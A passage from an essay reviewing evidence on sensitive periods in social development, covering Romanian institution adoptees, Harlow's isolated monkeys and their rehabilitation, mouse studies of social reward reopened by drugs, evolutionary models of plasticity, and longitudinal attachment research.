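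The help was not assigned at random. The children with the worst problems at 11 were probably the most likely to get it, and they also had the most room to improve, so some of the association could be regression to the mean. But the association was about as strong for children with mild autistic-like or ADHD symptoms as for those with severe ones. The result is suggestive at most, but it bears directly on whether later reinforcement can work. It gives some reason to think that the problems lasted partly because few children got the right kind of contrary experience.

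### Age at leaving and length of deprivation

Risk was much higher among children who had spent six to twelve months in an institution than among those who had spent less than six. According to Rizeq and colleagues, it did not rise further with longer stays. This pattern could reflect a sensitive period that opens at around six months, about when children begin to form selective attachments.

The study can't show whether the timing of deprivation mattered apart from its length, because nearly all the children entered institutions soon after birth. A child who left at 30 months had therefore been deprived for about 30 months, and one who left at 10 months for about 10. If the first child does worse, the cause may be that the deprivation continued into some sensitive stage, or only that it lasted longer. Statistical adjustment can't separate age at leaving from length of deprivation when the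 two are practically the same number. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine sensitive periods in any detail for this reason, and *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* notes the same difficulty in research on institutional care generally.

Harm did not keep increasing after six months, which counts against the simplest dose theory, in which every month adds the same harm, but several other theories remain possible. The damage might build up over six months and then level off, whatever the child's age. Or a sensitive period might begin at around six months of age, and even a little deprivation could disrupt it. The evidence that children with short stays did well is also weaker than the group size suggests, because nearly a third of that group, 21 children, came from family homes.

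Children can still benefit from joining a family after six months of age. Every child in the Bucharest foster care group was older than that when they joined a foster family, and foster care improved their attachment and IQ.

To separate the effects of timing and duration, researchers need children who spent similar lengths of time in institutions at different ages. *The impact of early life experiences on inhibitory control and working memory* (2024) comes close, comparing 35 children who entered at an average age of 7 months with 29 who entered at about 4 years. Both groups stayed for around 15 months. At about age seven, the early entrants did worst on tests of inhibitory control, working memory and learning, while the late entrants did not differ significantly from children who had never lived in an institution.

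That is the right comparison, and it supports an effect of timing. But the groups are small, and the late entrants' stays varied enormously in length. Children who enter an institution at four have also spent four years elsewhere, often in a family, and usually enter for different reasons from children abandoned as babies. The tests measured cognitive skills, so we would still need a similar comparison for social dispositions.

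Woodard and Pollak (2020), in *Is there evidence for sensitive periods in emotional development?*, point out that researchers often confuse the effect of an early experience with a sensitive period. Showing that a sensitive period exists requires comparing the effects of the same experience at different ages. Losing a finger at two has a lasting effect, but so does losing one at any other age, so the lasting effect is not evidence of a sensitive period. The British study included nobody who spent two years in such an institution starting at the age of eight. The lasting difference between long-stay and short-stay adoptees is therefore an effect of early experience, but the study cannot establish whether it also reflects a sensitive period.

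Zeanah and colleagues had already conceded much of this in a review of research on institutions. They found that in most areas of development, children who had spent only their first four to six months in an institution were at no significantly greater long-term risk. They thought the evidence for sensitive periods after that age was "less compelling", and concluded only that better care should come as early as possible. Child protection officials can follow that rule without knowing whether the harm comes from timing or duration, because it is sound in either case.

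Zeanah and colleagues have a scientific reply. If a social behaviour depends on many brain circuits, each with its own timetable, it would show no sharp cut-off even if each circuit had one. Woodard and Pollak would probably accept the premise, since they also expect emotional development to involve several overlapping periods, for instance in learning fear or processing rewards. But a theory compatible with both a sharp cut-off and a smooth decline gains little support from observing either. Sensitive periods in social development therefore remain possible, but the evidence for them would have to come from measuring the circuits or comparing children deprived at different ages.

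### Is friendliness to strangers a value?

Disinhibited social engagement looks more like an attitude towards other people than anything else the team measured. In a closer study of the young adults, 21 of the 72 long-stay adoptees met the criteria, meaning that their parents reported at least two of five signs, such as asking intrusive questions of people they had just met. Interviewers who had never met the adoptees also saw signs of it during their visit in 41% of the long-stay group, compared with 1% of the UK and short-stay adoptees, which suggests that parents were not just describing the child they remembered. Nearly half the long-stay group also recognized some difficulty of this kind in themselves.

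The disinhibited adults' openness to strangers is unlikely to reflect a value, in the sense of a considered preference for treating everyone as a friend. People with that value would presumably care more than others about how strangers felt, but parents rated the disinhibited adults as more callous and unemotional. On a questionnaire about these traits, scored from 0 to 72, they averaged 33, compared with 21 for the other long-stay adults and 20 for the remaining adoptees. However, the same parents rated both disinhibition and callousness, and a parent worn out by a difficult son may rate him poorly on everything.

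The children's friendliness toward strangers may have begun as a strategy for getting attention. In an institution where staff come and go, a toddler who runs up to every adult gets more attention than one who waits. For some, the habit remained useful in adulthood because they had found jobs, in sales for example, where it helped to be open and friendly with people they didn't know.

Poor inhibition fits the rest of the evidence better. The disinhibited adults averaged 74 on a scale of ADHD symptoms where 50 is typical, while the other long-stay adults averaged 56. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues found that psychological therapy was associated with improvement in both ADHD symptoms and disinhibition, which would be expected if the two share a cause. On this view, the adoptees want roughly what other people want from strangers but are worse at holding back. A strategy learned in infancy and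 a weakness in inhibition could also reinforce each other, and the study cannot determine how much each contributes.

Disinhibited behaviour did not prevent these children from becoming attached to their adoptive parents. At six, 53% of the disinhibited children were securely attached, compared with 79% of the others. As adults, the two groups described their relationships with their parents in much the same way. A child can evidently form a late attachment to a particular adult without becoming wary of other adults.

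The friendliness also seems to do less harm than the word "disorder" suggests. The disinhibited adults were about as satisfied with life as everyone else, and their friendships were not significantly worse than those of the other long-stay adults. Two thirds were unemployed, but disinhibition no longer predicted unemployment after the researchers controlled for ADHD symptoms, autistic-like traits, callousness and IQ. In Bucharest, Guyon-Harris and colleagues had linked early signs of disinhibition to poorer functioning in early adolescence. The accompanying problems may explain that link too, although 21 people are too few to be sure.

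### Stress responses at puberty

The body's response to stress is the best human example of an early effect that persisted for years in good homes and then changed. During stress, a hormonal system releases cortisol, which helps the body cope. *Recalibration of the stress response system over adult development*, a 2023 review, describes earlier work by the psychologist Megan Gunnar on children adopted from institutions. Their cortisol responses were still blunted years after adoption into supportive homes, so the effect would have looked permanent at that point.

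Gunnar, DePasquale and colleagues (2019), in *Pubertal stress recalibration reverses the effects of early life stress*, then followed such children through puberty. They measured each child repeatedly to track change within individuals, whereas earlier evidence had come from comparing children at different stages. As the children matured, their cortisol responses moved towards those of children who had grown up in families. Gunnar and colleagues propose that the brain samples its surroundings again at puberty and resets the stress system to match. This fits with experiments on rodents, in which a richer environment around puberty can reverse the effects of early stress on this system.

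The human evidence is still limited. *Assessing the stability of psychobiological stress reactivity during adolescence* (2025) finds some support for recalibration, at least in young people who have lived in institutions, but notes that researchers have hardly explored what happens when puberty comes unusually early or late. *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* (2023) claims that infancy is a critical period for calibrating the stress system, based on lasting changes in monkeys whose mothers maltreated them. Even the limited evidence for recalibration counts against this claim, because infancy is only a sensitive period if a good home at puberty can reset the system.

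Puberty did not reset friendliness to strangers as it did cortisol. Among children adopted into British families, the gap in disinhibited behaviour between the long-stay group and the UK adoptees was 3.2 at age 11, 2.3 at 15 and 2.5 in adulthood, each with a standard error of about 0.8. These figures are too imprecise to rule out a modest narrowing at puberty, but a reset like the one in cortisol would have brought the gap close to zero.

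## Monkeys reared alone and the mouse window for social reward

In animal experiments, researchers can control when deprivation begins and what kind of care follows, which they can't do with children in institutions. In the 1960s Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, began raising rhesus monkeys alone from birth. His experiments became the best-known evidence that early deprivation does permanent social damage, although within a few years his own laboratory found a way to undo much of it.

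### Isolation from birth

In total isolation, an infant monkey lived in a closed chamber and never met another monkey. In partial isolation, it lived in a bare wire cage where it could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them. Harlow's methods were controversial, and ethical rules would most likely forbid the most extreme of them now, according to *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*.

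*Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates* (McKinney, Suomi and Harlow, 1975) describes how monkeys behaved after six to twelve months of total isolation. They spent most of their time clasping themselves, rocking and huddling, and they hardly played or groomed. As adults they almost never mated normally. They also fought inappropriate opponents, and might attack a newborn, which normal monkeys rarely do, or a dominant male.

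Monkeys kept in total isolation for three months were only temporarily disturbed. According to the webpage *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments*, Harlow and his colleagues concluded that the damage was reversible only if the isolation had lasted less than 90 days, which they equated with about six months for a human baby. After that, they thought, no amount of time with mothers or other young monkeys would help.

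Age mattered as well as duration. McKinney and colleagues report that isolation did less harm if it began some time after birth. The laboratory also confined monkeys of different ages in a steel trough called a vertical chamber. Four monkeys went in at 45 days old and stayed for six weeks. Eight months after coming out, they were still huddling and showed almost no social behaviour, though they had spent three days a week in a playroom with monkeys their own age. Three-year-olds confined for up to eighty days reacted differently, becoming less active and clinging to one another.

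This is close to the comparison Woodard and Pollak recommend, in which animals have the same experience at different ages. But the older monkeys had lived for three years before they were isolated, so their different reaction might have come from what they had already learned rather than from lower plasticity.

Monkeys reared in isolation could still learn. *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey* (Strongin, Gluck and Frank, 1977) cites tests in which isolates did about as well as normally reared monkeys on all but complex tasks. If they learned at a roughly normal rate, at least on simple problems, it is puzzling that they learned so little about other monkeys in later life, even over years.

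### Why the first attempts failed

*Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) reviews several attempts to rehabilitate such monkeys. In the most obvious one, researchers put pairs of monkeys that had been isolated for six months into a playroom every day with pairs of normal monkeys of the same age. Over eight months the isolates explored less, approached others less and played less than the normal monkeys, who often attacked them without provocation. From about the fifth month the isolates began to play, but only with each other.

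Monkeys isolated for a full year recovered even less. By then, normal monkeys of the same age were strong and aggressive, and they attacked the isolates so violently that the researchers had to stop after ten weeks.

Under the learning rule described earlier, a disposition weakens only when experience contradicts it. The isolates spent plenty of time with other monkeys in these sessions, but got little evidence that company was rewarding. An isolate that shrinks from other monkeys and is then bitten by them learns that it was right to avoid them. These results therefore don't show that a year of isolation fixes a monkey's behaviour permanently.

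Other attempts removed the danger. Researchers gave four isolates heated cloth dummies to cling to. Each monkey lived alone with its dummy for two weeks, and then the monkeys were put together in pairs. The isolates soon clung to the dummies and became less disturbed. Once paired, they began to play almost immediately, but clumsily, and they played no better six months later. Researchers also tried showing monkeys photographs of other monkeys during isolation, introducing them gradually to their new surroundings, and giving them electric shocks for failing to approach others. These methods worked even less well.

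One recovery was accidental. Harlow's group had impregnated several females that had grown up in isolation. Most of these mothers ignored or abused their first infants, and some killed them. The surviving infants kept trying to cling to their mothers for weeks, despite being pushed away. From the fourth month onward, mothers whose infants had managed to get hold of them punished the infants less than normal mothers do and let them nurse more.

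Mothers that improved in this way were adequate or good mothers to their later infants. Mothers that had abused or ignored the first infant for the whole six months usually treated later ones badly too. The comparison wasn't randomized, and the mothers that improved may have been less damaged to begin with. Still, each mother was an adult, and what she learned from one infant carried over to the next, though not to mating, which remained abnormal.

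Harlow and Suomi concluded that each kind of companion had lacked something. Normal monkeys of the same age could show an isolated monkey how to play, but they frightened it. Infants and cloth dummies got it used to being touched but did little more for it. A better companion would be gentle at first and become more demanding as the isolated monkey improved.

### Younger monkeys as therapists

A normal monkey of three or four months fits this description closely, because it still clings, is too young to be dangerous, and is just starting to play. Harlow and Suomi therefore chose four normal three-month-old females, which they called therapists, and paired them with four males that had spent their first six months in total isolation.

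For a month after a two-week baseline, each isolate spent two hours a day, three days a week, with the therapist in the next cage. Over the next 20 weeks, the researchers gradually replaced these sessions with ones in a playroom, where two isolates met two therapists.

At first the isolates huddled in a corner, and the therapists went over and clung to them. Within a week, in the home cages, the isolates were clinging back. Within two weeks they responded to the therapists' attempts to play. By the sixth month, rocking and repetitive movements were as rare in the isolates as in the therapists, and self-clasping and huddling had fallen to normal or nearly normal levels. At a year old, the isolates explored, moved around and played roughly as often as the therapists. Their play also recovered well in the playroom, which was larger and less familiar, but a little less completely.

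Contact with the therapists seems to have allowed the isolates to develop a kind of play that the therapists had never shown them, so the isolates were probably not just copying. Young male monkeys wrestle and pretend to bite, while females mostly chase each other. The only normal monkeys the isolates had played with were female, yet by the end the isolates played mainly like males.

The study was small, with four isolates and no matching untreated group at the same time. Harlow and Suomi compared them with isolates from earlier experiments, which had done so badly for so long that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A more serious limitation is that the therapy began as soon as the isolation ended, when the monkeys were only six months old, so the study can't show whether the same treatment would have worked years later. It also ended before the monkeys were old enough to mate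 or raise infants.

Melinda Novak and Harlow extended the result in 1975 to monkeys isolated for their entire first year, the group that had seemed beyond help. They let the isolates get used to their new surroundings before introducing younger companions, and these monkeys too recovered much of their social behaviour. The isolates had been raised the same way as those in the earlier, failed attempts with companions of the same age, and only their treatment after isolation differed.

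McKinney and colleagues therefore reject a rigid critical period for social behaviour in monkeys. In the terms used for the kittens' eyes, the first year is at most a sensitive period. The monkeys that rocked in their cages for years had a lasting disposition but not a fixed one, even though every attempt to change it before 1971 had failed.

### An adult isolate

Strongin and colleagues tried the treatment on a much older animal. Their subject, a female called E15, had spent her first nine months in total isolation and most of the next ten years alone in a wire cage. When she was eleven, they moved a three-month-old infant in with her for 20 weeks. Observers recorded her behaviour for five minutes every day. The table shows each kind of behaviour as a percentage of all they recorded.

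| Behaviour | Alone, before the infant came | Weeks 1–4 with the infant | Weeks 17–20 with the infant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social (grooming, contact, signals) | not applicable | 0.7 | 16.6 |
| Self-directed (grooming or mouthing herself, sitting idle) | 31.2 | 1.1 | 12.5 |
| Disturbed (slapping or biting herself, pacing) | 16.1 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

Social behaviour rose about 24-fold, though from almost nothing. E15 slept with the infant, groomed it and sometimes let it nurse. She behaved much the same way with an unfamiliar infant in the tenth week, so she had learned something about infants in general.

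Her disturbed behaviour did not fall reliably over the 20 weeks, and Strongin and colleagues regard it as unchanged. It was lower at the end than when she had lived alone, but they had observed her alone for only a week. They also mention a fifteen-year-old male, reared in partial isolation, who lived with an infant for seven months. He too became more sociable but kept biting and slapping himself.

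The gains disappeared when the researchers put E15 in a large run with six other adult isolates. The researchers saw no social behaviour for the first two weeks, and she was still avoiding the others months later. Adult isolates are aggressive and socially incompetent, so she might have done better with calm, normal adults. But the result does show that learning to live with an infant had not given her a general liking for company.

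Strongin and colleagues conclude that treatment should start early and that adults need direct treatment for self-injury as well as company. That seems right as practical advice, but one monkey is weak evidence that plasticity had fallen. E15 was older than the young isolates, but she had also had ten years to practise biting herself with nobody to interrupt her.

Drugs may help with problems that company doesn't relieve. In a pilot study, McKinney and colleagues treated four monkeys that had experienced partial isolation and other trauma in their first year. At two and a half, the monkeys began daily doses of chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic. Within four to eight weeks they clasped and mouthed themselves much less, and some began to play a little. The drug might have treated the disturbance directly, or it might have made the monkeys less afraid of one another, so that they could finally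 experience company.

Some effects of early rearing on monkeys have proved harder to reverse. Conti, Hansman and colleagues (2012), in *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity*, analysed the health records of 231 rhesus monkeys. Researchers had randomly assigned the monkeys at birth to grow up with their mothers, with other infants, or with a dummy mother and some contact with other infants. Those reared without their mothers had worse long-run health, and a normal social environment later in life did not make up for it. This is far stronger causal evidence than any study of four isolates. But it concerns health, and the later experience was ordinary group life, which had also failed to help Harlow's isolates, so it is little evidence of what a more carefully chosen experience could do for a social disposition.

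### Young mice and social reward

Mice are fully grown within a few months, and researchers can examine their brains much more closely than those of monkeys or children. In a 2012 study, Manabu Makinodan, Gabriel Corfas and colleagues housed mice alone for two weeks immediately after weaning, then returned them to groups. As adults, the mice were less sociable and had poorer working memory. The nerve fibres in their prefrontal cortex, which is involved in both, had thinner myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals. Two weeks alone at a later age did not have these effects.

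The same experience affected the mice differently at different ages, which is good evidence of a sensitive period. It is weaker evidence that the damage was permanent, because the mice went back to ordinary company, and the monkey experiments show that animals in ordinary company can recover far less than they are capable of.

Romain Nardou, Gül Dölen and colleagues (2019) measured how strongly a mouse learns to like a place where it has had company, which is closer to a preference. The mouse spends a day with its cage mates on one kind of bedding and a day alone on another. It is then left by itself with access to both. If it spends more time on the social bedding than it did before training, it has learned to associate that bedding with the reward of being with others. The effect was strongest at about six weeks, in adolescence, and adults showed hardly any.

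This method is called conditioned place preference, and a low score on it can have more than one cause. An adult mouse might enjoy company as much as ever but no longer learn from it, which would be a fall in the learning rate in the learning rule. Or it might still learn well but find a day with its cage mates less rewarding than an adolescent does, which would be a fall in the reward. Either change would leave the mouse indifferent to the bedding.

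The brain measurements, summarized in *Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* (Lepow, Morishita and Yehuda, 2021), favour a change in learning. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, can weaken certain connections in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain that handles reward. Weakening connections, like strengthening them, is a form of learning. The size of this effect changes with age, along with the mice's ability to learn from social reward.

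Nardou and colleagues then gave adult mice MDMA (ecstasy). The adults began to learn from social reward again, and oxytocin weakened the connections as it does in young mice. Lepow and colleagues attribute this to MDMA binding to the molecule that removes serotonin from the gaps between neurons, which eventually increases the number of oxytocin receptors.

Cocaine also changes neurons in the reward system, but it did not restore social learning, so making the brain more changeable in some general way isn't enough. MDMA restored this learning only when the mice received the drug in the company of other mice.

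In a second paper, published in 2023, the same group reported that psilocybin, LSD, ibogaine and ketamine also restored social reward learning in adult mice. The effect outlasted the drugs by a few days for ketamine and by weeks for the others. Drugs whose effects last longer in people also restored the learning for longer in mice. Because these drugs act on different receptors, Nardou and colleagues looked for a shared effect downstream of the receptors. They found changes in the activity of genes for the extracellular matrix, the mesh of molecules that surrounds neurons and helps hold their connections in place.

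Nardou and colleagues call the adolescent stage a critical period, but by the definition used for the kittens it is a sensitive period, because a later experience, in this case a drug, can restore the learning. The mouse experiments show that adults form fewer new preferences from company and that a drug can change this. They don't show whether a preference formed in adolescence is hard to remove, which is the question that matters most for values. Forming and losing preferences might depend on the same plasticity, but a person who rarely acquires new tastes may still lose old ones.

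### What reopening a window does

A drug that reopens a window makes a circuit easier to change, and how the circuit changes depends on what the animal experiences while it stays that way. For example, an adult mouse given MDMA comes to prefer one kind of bedding only after spending time on it with other mice. Reopening a window does not have to return the brain to an earlier state or erase early learning.

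In experiments on vision and fear, drugs such as fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac, made the effects of an experience last, but researchers still had to provide the experience. Lepow and colleagues describe adult rats with one weak eye that received long-term fluoxetine. The rats recovered their vision completely if they also had to use the weak eye. In the fear experiments, researchers teach a mouse to fear a signal and then present the signal many times without harm. In adult mice the fear usually fades and later comes back. When the mice also received fluoxetine or a similar drug, the fear did not return.

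Lepow and colleagues suggest that psychedelic drugs might assist psychotherapy in the same way. The drug would make certain circuits changeable, and a conversation in safe surroundings would provide the new experience. They point out that many people take psychedelics for recreation without recovering from psychiatric illness, and that some come to harm, which would be expected if the outcome depends on the experience that accompanies the drug. But the idea is still a hypothesis. When they wrote, nobody had a test that could detect a critical period reopening in a living person, and there was no known connection between the window for vision and the window for social reward.

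If this is right, a period of greater plasticity is risky as well as useful. A child, or an adult whose social learning had reopened, could learn to trust people who deserved it or just as easily develop new fears from being treated badly.

The therapist monkeys had a similar effect without a drug. There is no evidence that they made the isolates' brains more plastic. A simpler explanation is that the isolates could learn all along but had never had the right social experience. Their recovery therefore doesn't show that a window had reopened.

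### Biological brakes

In 2004 Knudsen wrote that nobody had demonstrated, for any circuit, how a sensitive period ends. In 2021 Lepow and colleagues wrote that researchers had largely worked this out for the visual cortex. The adult brain acquires molecular brakes on plasticity rather than simply wearing out, and removing some of these brakes restores a good deal of that plasticity.

One brake on plasticity is the perineuronal net, a dense coating that forms around certain neurons and stabilizes their connections. Another is myelin, which carries signals that stop nerve fibres from sprouting. Lynx proteins are a third, and they make neurons less responsive to one of the chemicals released during attention. The balance between neurons that excite their neighbours and neurons that inhibit them also shifts as the window opens and closes. Fluoxetine seems to restore plasticity in rats partly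 by reducing inhibition.

Some of the same molecules are involved in fear memories in the amygdala, hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, so emotional learning plausibly has brakes too. But Lepow and colleagues doubt that all sensitive periods share one mechanism, and think psychedelics probably couldn't reopen every kind.

Brakes on plasticity explain how a window closes, but it is less obvious why animals have them, since an animal that kept learning at full speed could adapt to anything.

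### Why evolution might close a window

According to *What Do Evolutionary Models Teach Us About Sensitive Periods in Psychological Development?*, many psychologists and biologists regard sensitive periods as by-products of development. On that view, earlier circuits become harder to change because later ones build on them. The review argues that this explains some cases but is incomplete, because sensitive periods vary so much between species, between individuals and between traits in the same individual. Natural selection may also have shaped their timing.

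The usual evolutionary argument is that a young animal doesn't know whether it lives in a safe place or a dangerous one, and uses each experience to estimate which. The first few experiences change its estimate a lot. Once it has had many that agree, one more changes the estimate very little, even if the animal is as good at learning as before.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a newborn animal starts out thinking that safe and dangerous surroundings are equally likely, and each clue it receives is right 75% of the time. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, each clue multiplies the odds of what it indicates by 0.75/0.25, or 3. The first clue indicating danger raises the probability of danger from 50% to 75%. Four such clues bring the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the fifth clue indicates safety, the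 odds of danger fall to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. That clue lowers the animal's estimate by about two percentage points, but would have lowered it by 25 at birth.

The animal in this example has no brake and no closed window. Four contrary clues would take it back to 50%, and more would change its mind. In the learning rule used earlier, its behavior would look like a learning rate that falls with experience.

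The same reasoning explains why a window might stay open. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021), in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods*, note that in most earlier models plasticity lasts as long as the animal remains uncertain. The visual cortex of kittens raised in darkness stays plastic for longer, which fits this well because the kittens have had no visual cues.

In those earlier models, the sensitive period nearly always came at the start of life. The models also assumed that clues are equally reliable at every age, which is often untrue. Walasek and colleagues give the example of a young male animal judging how well he will fight as an adult. His size relative to his rivals is a poor clue early on and a much better one when he is nearly grown.

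In Walasek and colleagues' model, an animal lives in one of two kinds of environment for 20 periods. In each period it receives a clue about which kind it is in, then either waits or takes an irreversible step towards a body or behavior suited to one kind or the other. Waiting brings more information but leaves less time to specialize. At the end, the animal gains fitness for steps that suit its environment and loses fitness for steps that don't. They calculated the best strategy when the reliability of clues rose from 55% to 95% over development, fell from 95% to 55%, or rose and then fell.

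To measure plasticity, researchers simulated a kind of adoption study that nobody could carry out on children. They took 10,000 pairs of simulated identical twins that followed the best strategy, separated each pair at some age, and gave one twin the opposite clues from then on. The more the twins differed as adults, the more plastic they had been when separated.

Sensitive periods late in development evolved only when clues became more reliable with age. When reliability fell, plasticity was highest at the start. The invented example shows why. Suppose that after four clues indicating danger, the next one indicates safety and is right 95% of the time. It divides the odds of danger by 19, and the animal's confidence that it is in danger falls from 99% to 81%. A second clue like it lowers that confidence to 18%, so two reliable late clues outweigh four less reliable early ones.

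Adolescence may provide better clues about adult life than earlier childhood does. What other teenagers think of a fifteen-year-old probably predicts her adult social life better than anything that happened at nursery school. Walasek and colleagues cite research on guinea pigs that moved into a new colony after living in a large one. Those that moved in adolescence became less stressed and aggressive as adults than those that moved earlier. It would also make sense for cortisol to recalibrate at puberty if a child's surroundings at that age are a better guide to adult life than those of infancy.

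The model assumes that its steps are irreversible, so it can't show that early dispositions are. That assumption suits a shell or a set of horns better than a preference. The model also assumes that an animal's surroundings never change, so an old clue is as relevant as a new one of the same quality. That assumption fails for a child who moves from an institution to a family. An animal whose ancestors often moved between good and bad surroundings would do well to give recent clues more weight.

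The uncertainty and brake explanations are compatible, since natural selection may have produced the brakes because early clues were usually enough for most animals. But they differ on what it would take to change a disposition later. If a person is merely confident, clearer and more reliable evidence should work without any drug, whereas if a brake is keeping the circuit from changing, even excellent evidence may have little effect until something releases the brake. E15 learned to groom an infant at eleven, so a different kind of company was enough to change at least that part of her social behaviour.

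## Attachment from infancy to adulthood in ordinary families

Few children grow up in anything like a Romanian institution or one of Harlow's chambers. Care in ordinary families differs in smaller ways, such as how quickly and consistently a mother notices that her baby is upset. John Bowlby thought that children learn from such care whether other people will be there when needed, and carry these expectations into later relationships. He called the expectations a working model and thought that later experience could revise them. Several studies that followed people from infancy into their twenties or thirties mostly find that early care and attachment predict adult attachment only weakly.

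### How researchers measure attachment

In Mary Ainsworth's Strange Situation, the standard attachment procedure for infants, a parent leaves a one-year-old in an unfamiliar room and then comes back. *Attachment and Chronic Pain in Children and Adolescents* summarizes how coders classify the infant's reaction. Secure infants protest when the parent leaves and seek her out when she returns. Anxious-ambivalent infants become very distressed and are hard to settle afterwards. Avoidant infants show little distress and ignore the parent's return. Mary Main later added a disorganized category for infants who mix approach and avoidance.

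Attachment measures for adults rely on what people say. In the Adult Attachment Interview, people describe their childhoods, and coders score how coherent the description is rather than how happy the childhood was. A man who gives a coherent account of harsh parents can therefore count as secure. Roisman, Padrón and colleagues (2002), in *Earned-Secure Attachment Status in Retrospect and Prospect*, call such people "earned-secure".

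Other researchers use questionnaires. In *A Prospective Longitudinal Study of the Associations Between Childhood and Adolescent Interpersonal Experiences*, Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues (2025) asked adults to rate statements such as "I'm afraid that this person may abandon me" from 1 to 7. The answers give one score for anxiety about rejection and another for avoidance of closeness.

The infant procedure records how a child behaves with one parent. The interview records how an adult talks about the past, and the questionnaire records what adults believe about their own feelings, so even the two adult methods are not interchangeable. The same adult can also feel more secure with one person than with another. Dugan and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.20 between attachment in one close relationship and in another. In *Shared and Distinctive Origins and Correlates of Adult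 Attachment Representations*, Haydon, Collins and colleagues (2012) therefore gave 112 people two interviews, one about childhood and one about their current partner.

If an infant classification fails to predict an adult score, attachment may have changed, or the two methods may have measured different things. Random error also weakens the observed correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30, and 70% of the variation in infant scores and 80% in adult scores is real rather than error. The observed correlation would be 0.30 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.22.

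### Fraley's two models

Fraley (2002), in *Attachment Stability From Infancy to Adulthood*, compared two mathematical accounts of what becomes of early attachment. In the revisionist model, a person's attachment each year depends only on the previous year's attachment and on new experience:

attachment this year = *a* × attachment last year + new experience

If new experiences are unrelated to old ones and people differ by about as much each year, the correlation between attachment now and attachment *n* years later is *a*ⁿ, where *a* is the correlation from one year to the next. If *a* is 0.8, the correlation after 18 years is 0.8¹⁸, or about 0.02. This is the simple learning rule used earlier, with a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward that varies at random from year to year. In this model, the influence of infancy fades gradually as each year's experiences replace a little more of it.

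The prototype model adds a term for a representation formed early in life that does not change:

attachment this year = *a* × attachment last year + *b* × prototype + new experience

With a prototype, the correlation falls at first and then levels off above zero. In a simple version, the prototype accounts for a share *s* of the differences between people in any year, and everything else has a year-to-year correlation of *r*. The correlation after *n* years is then *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*ⁿ. The table uses an invented *s* of 0.3 and sets *r* at 0.71 so that both models start from the same year-to-year correlation.

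| Years between measurements | Revisionist model | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Researchers can't tell the models apart over one year. In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) argue that, for psychological traits in general, a single correlation reveals little about whether a trait endures, and that researchers need to see how correlations change as the interval grows. Their example is neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. In pooled data, scores at age one correlated 0.30 with scores at two, 0.22 with scores at four and 0.18 with scores at twenty. They conclude that the correlations for neuroticism level off at a modest value, roughly 0.20 to 0.30.

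Both models allow people to change, but they differ on whether the change lasts. Suppose an anxious man becomes more secure during a few good years with a reliable partner, and then the relationship ends. In the revisionist model, his new level of security is the starting point for any later change. In the prototype model, he drifts back towards the level set by his prototype unless the good experiences continue. If the prototype model is right, later reinforcement works, but its effects fade after it stops.

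Fraley pooled the longitudinal studies available in 2002 and concluded that attachment security was moderately stable over the first 19 years of life. The prototype model fitted the pattern of correlations better than the revisionist model.

### Tests of the two models

Later studies have mostly supported his view. In *Patterns of Stability in Adult Attachment*, Vicary, Fraley and Brumbaugh measured attachment in 203 adults every day for a month and in another 388 every week for a year, and the prototype model fitted best. In *Stability of Attachment Style in Adolescence*, Jones, Fraley and colleagues followed 176 adolescents for five years from about age 14. The prototype model fitted better there too, though the adolescents' attachment was less stable than that of adults. It also fitted better in *Developmental processes across the first two years of parenthood*, a study of 162 first-time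 mothers under financial strain.

*An empirical test of prototype and revisionist models of attachment stability* followed 157 children for six years from about age 11. It used both a questionnaire and a storytelling test like the one in Bucharest, and the prototype model fitted the results of both better than the revisionist model did. The questionnaire alone would be weaker evidence, because a person's habitual way of filling in questionnaires could produce a plateau in its results.

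However, none of these studies began in infancy. A plateau that starts at age 11 or 25 shows that something lasting was in place by then, but not that it came from the first year of life. A plateau over a month or a year may also be the start of a very slow decline.

The pooled evidence on long intervals is less favourable to the prototype model. A meta-analysis of 127 papers, covering 21,072 attachments to mothers and fathers, found an average correlation of 0.39 between two measurements. Stability was lower over more than five years than over less than two, and was no longer significant over more than 15 years. This is roughly what the revisionist model predicts, but it is not decisive, because few studies last that long and a correlation of 0.15 or 0.20 could easily be non-significant in a small sample.

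An infant's attachment classification only weakly predicts the child's classification by the start of school. A second meta-analysis included only methods based on the Strange Situation, which reduces the problem of comparing different instruments. It found a correlation of 0.28 for secure versus insecure attachment from infancy to the preschool and early school years. There were also signs of publication bias, so the true figure may be lower.

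An Australian study, *Infant and preschool attachment, continuity and relationship to caregiving sensitivity*, illustrates what a correlation of this size means for children. Of the 88 secure infants, 70 (80%) were still secure at preschool age, and 41 of the 73 insecure infants (56%) had become secure. This difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

This makes Fraley's question harder to settle. Once the correlation has fallen below 0.3 within a few years, a plateau at 0.15 looks much like a slow decline to zero, and telling them apart at age thirty would take a very large sample.

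### People followed from infancy into their thirties

*Attachment security in infancy and early adulthood* found unusually high stability. About 35 of its 50 participants received the same classification as infants and twenty years later. The Minnesota Longitudinal Study of Risk and Adaptation, which began in the 1970s with mothers living in poverty, has followed its participants for longer. Young, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Childhood attachment and adult personality*, analysed 170 of them and found that early security predicted three of the five major personality traits at age 32, with secure children becoming more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic adults.

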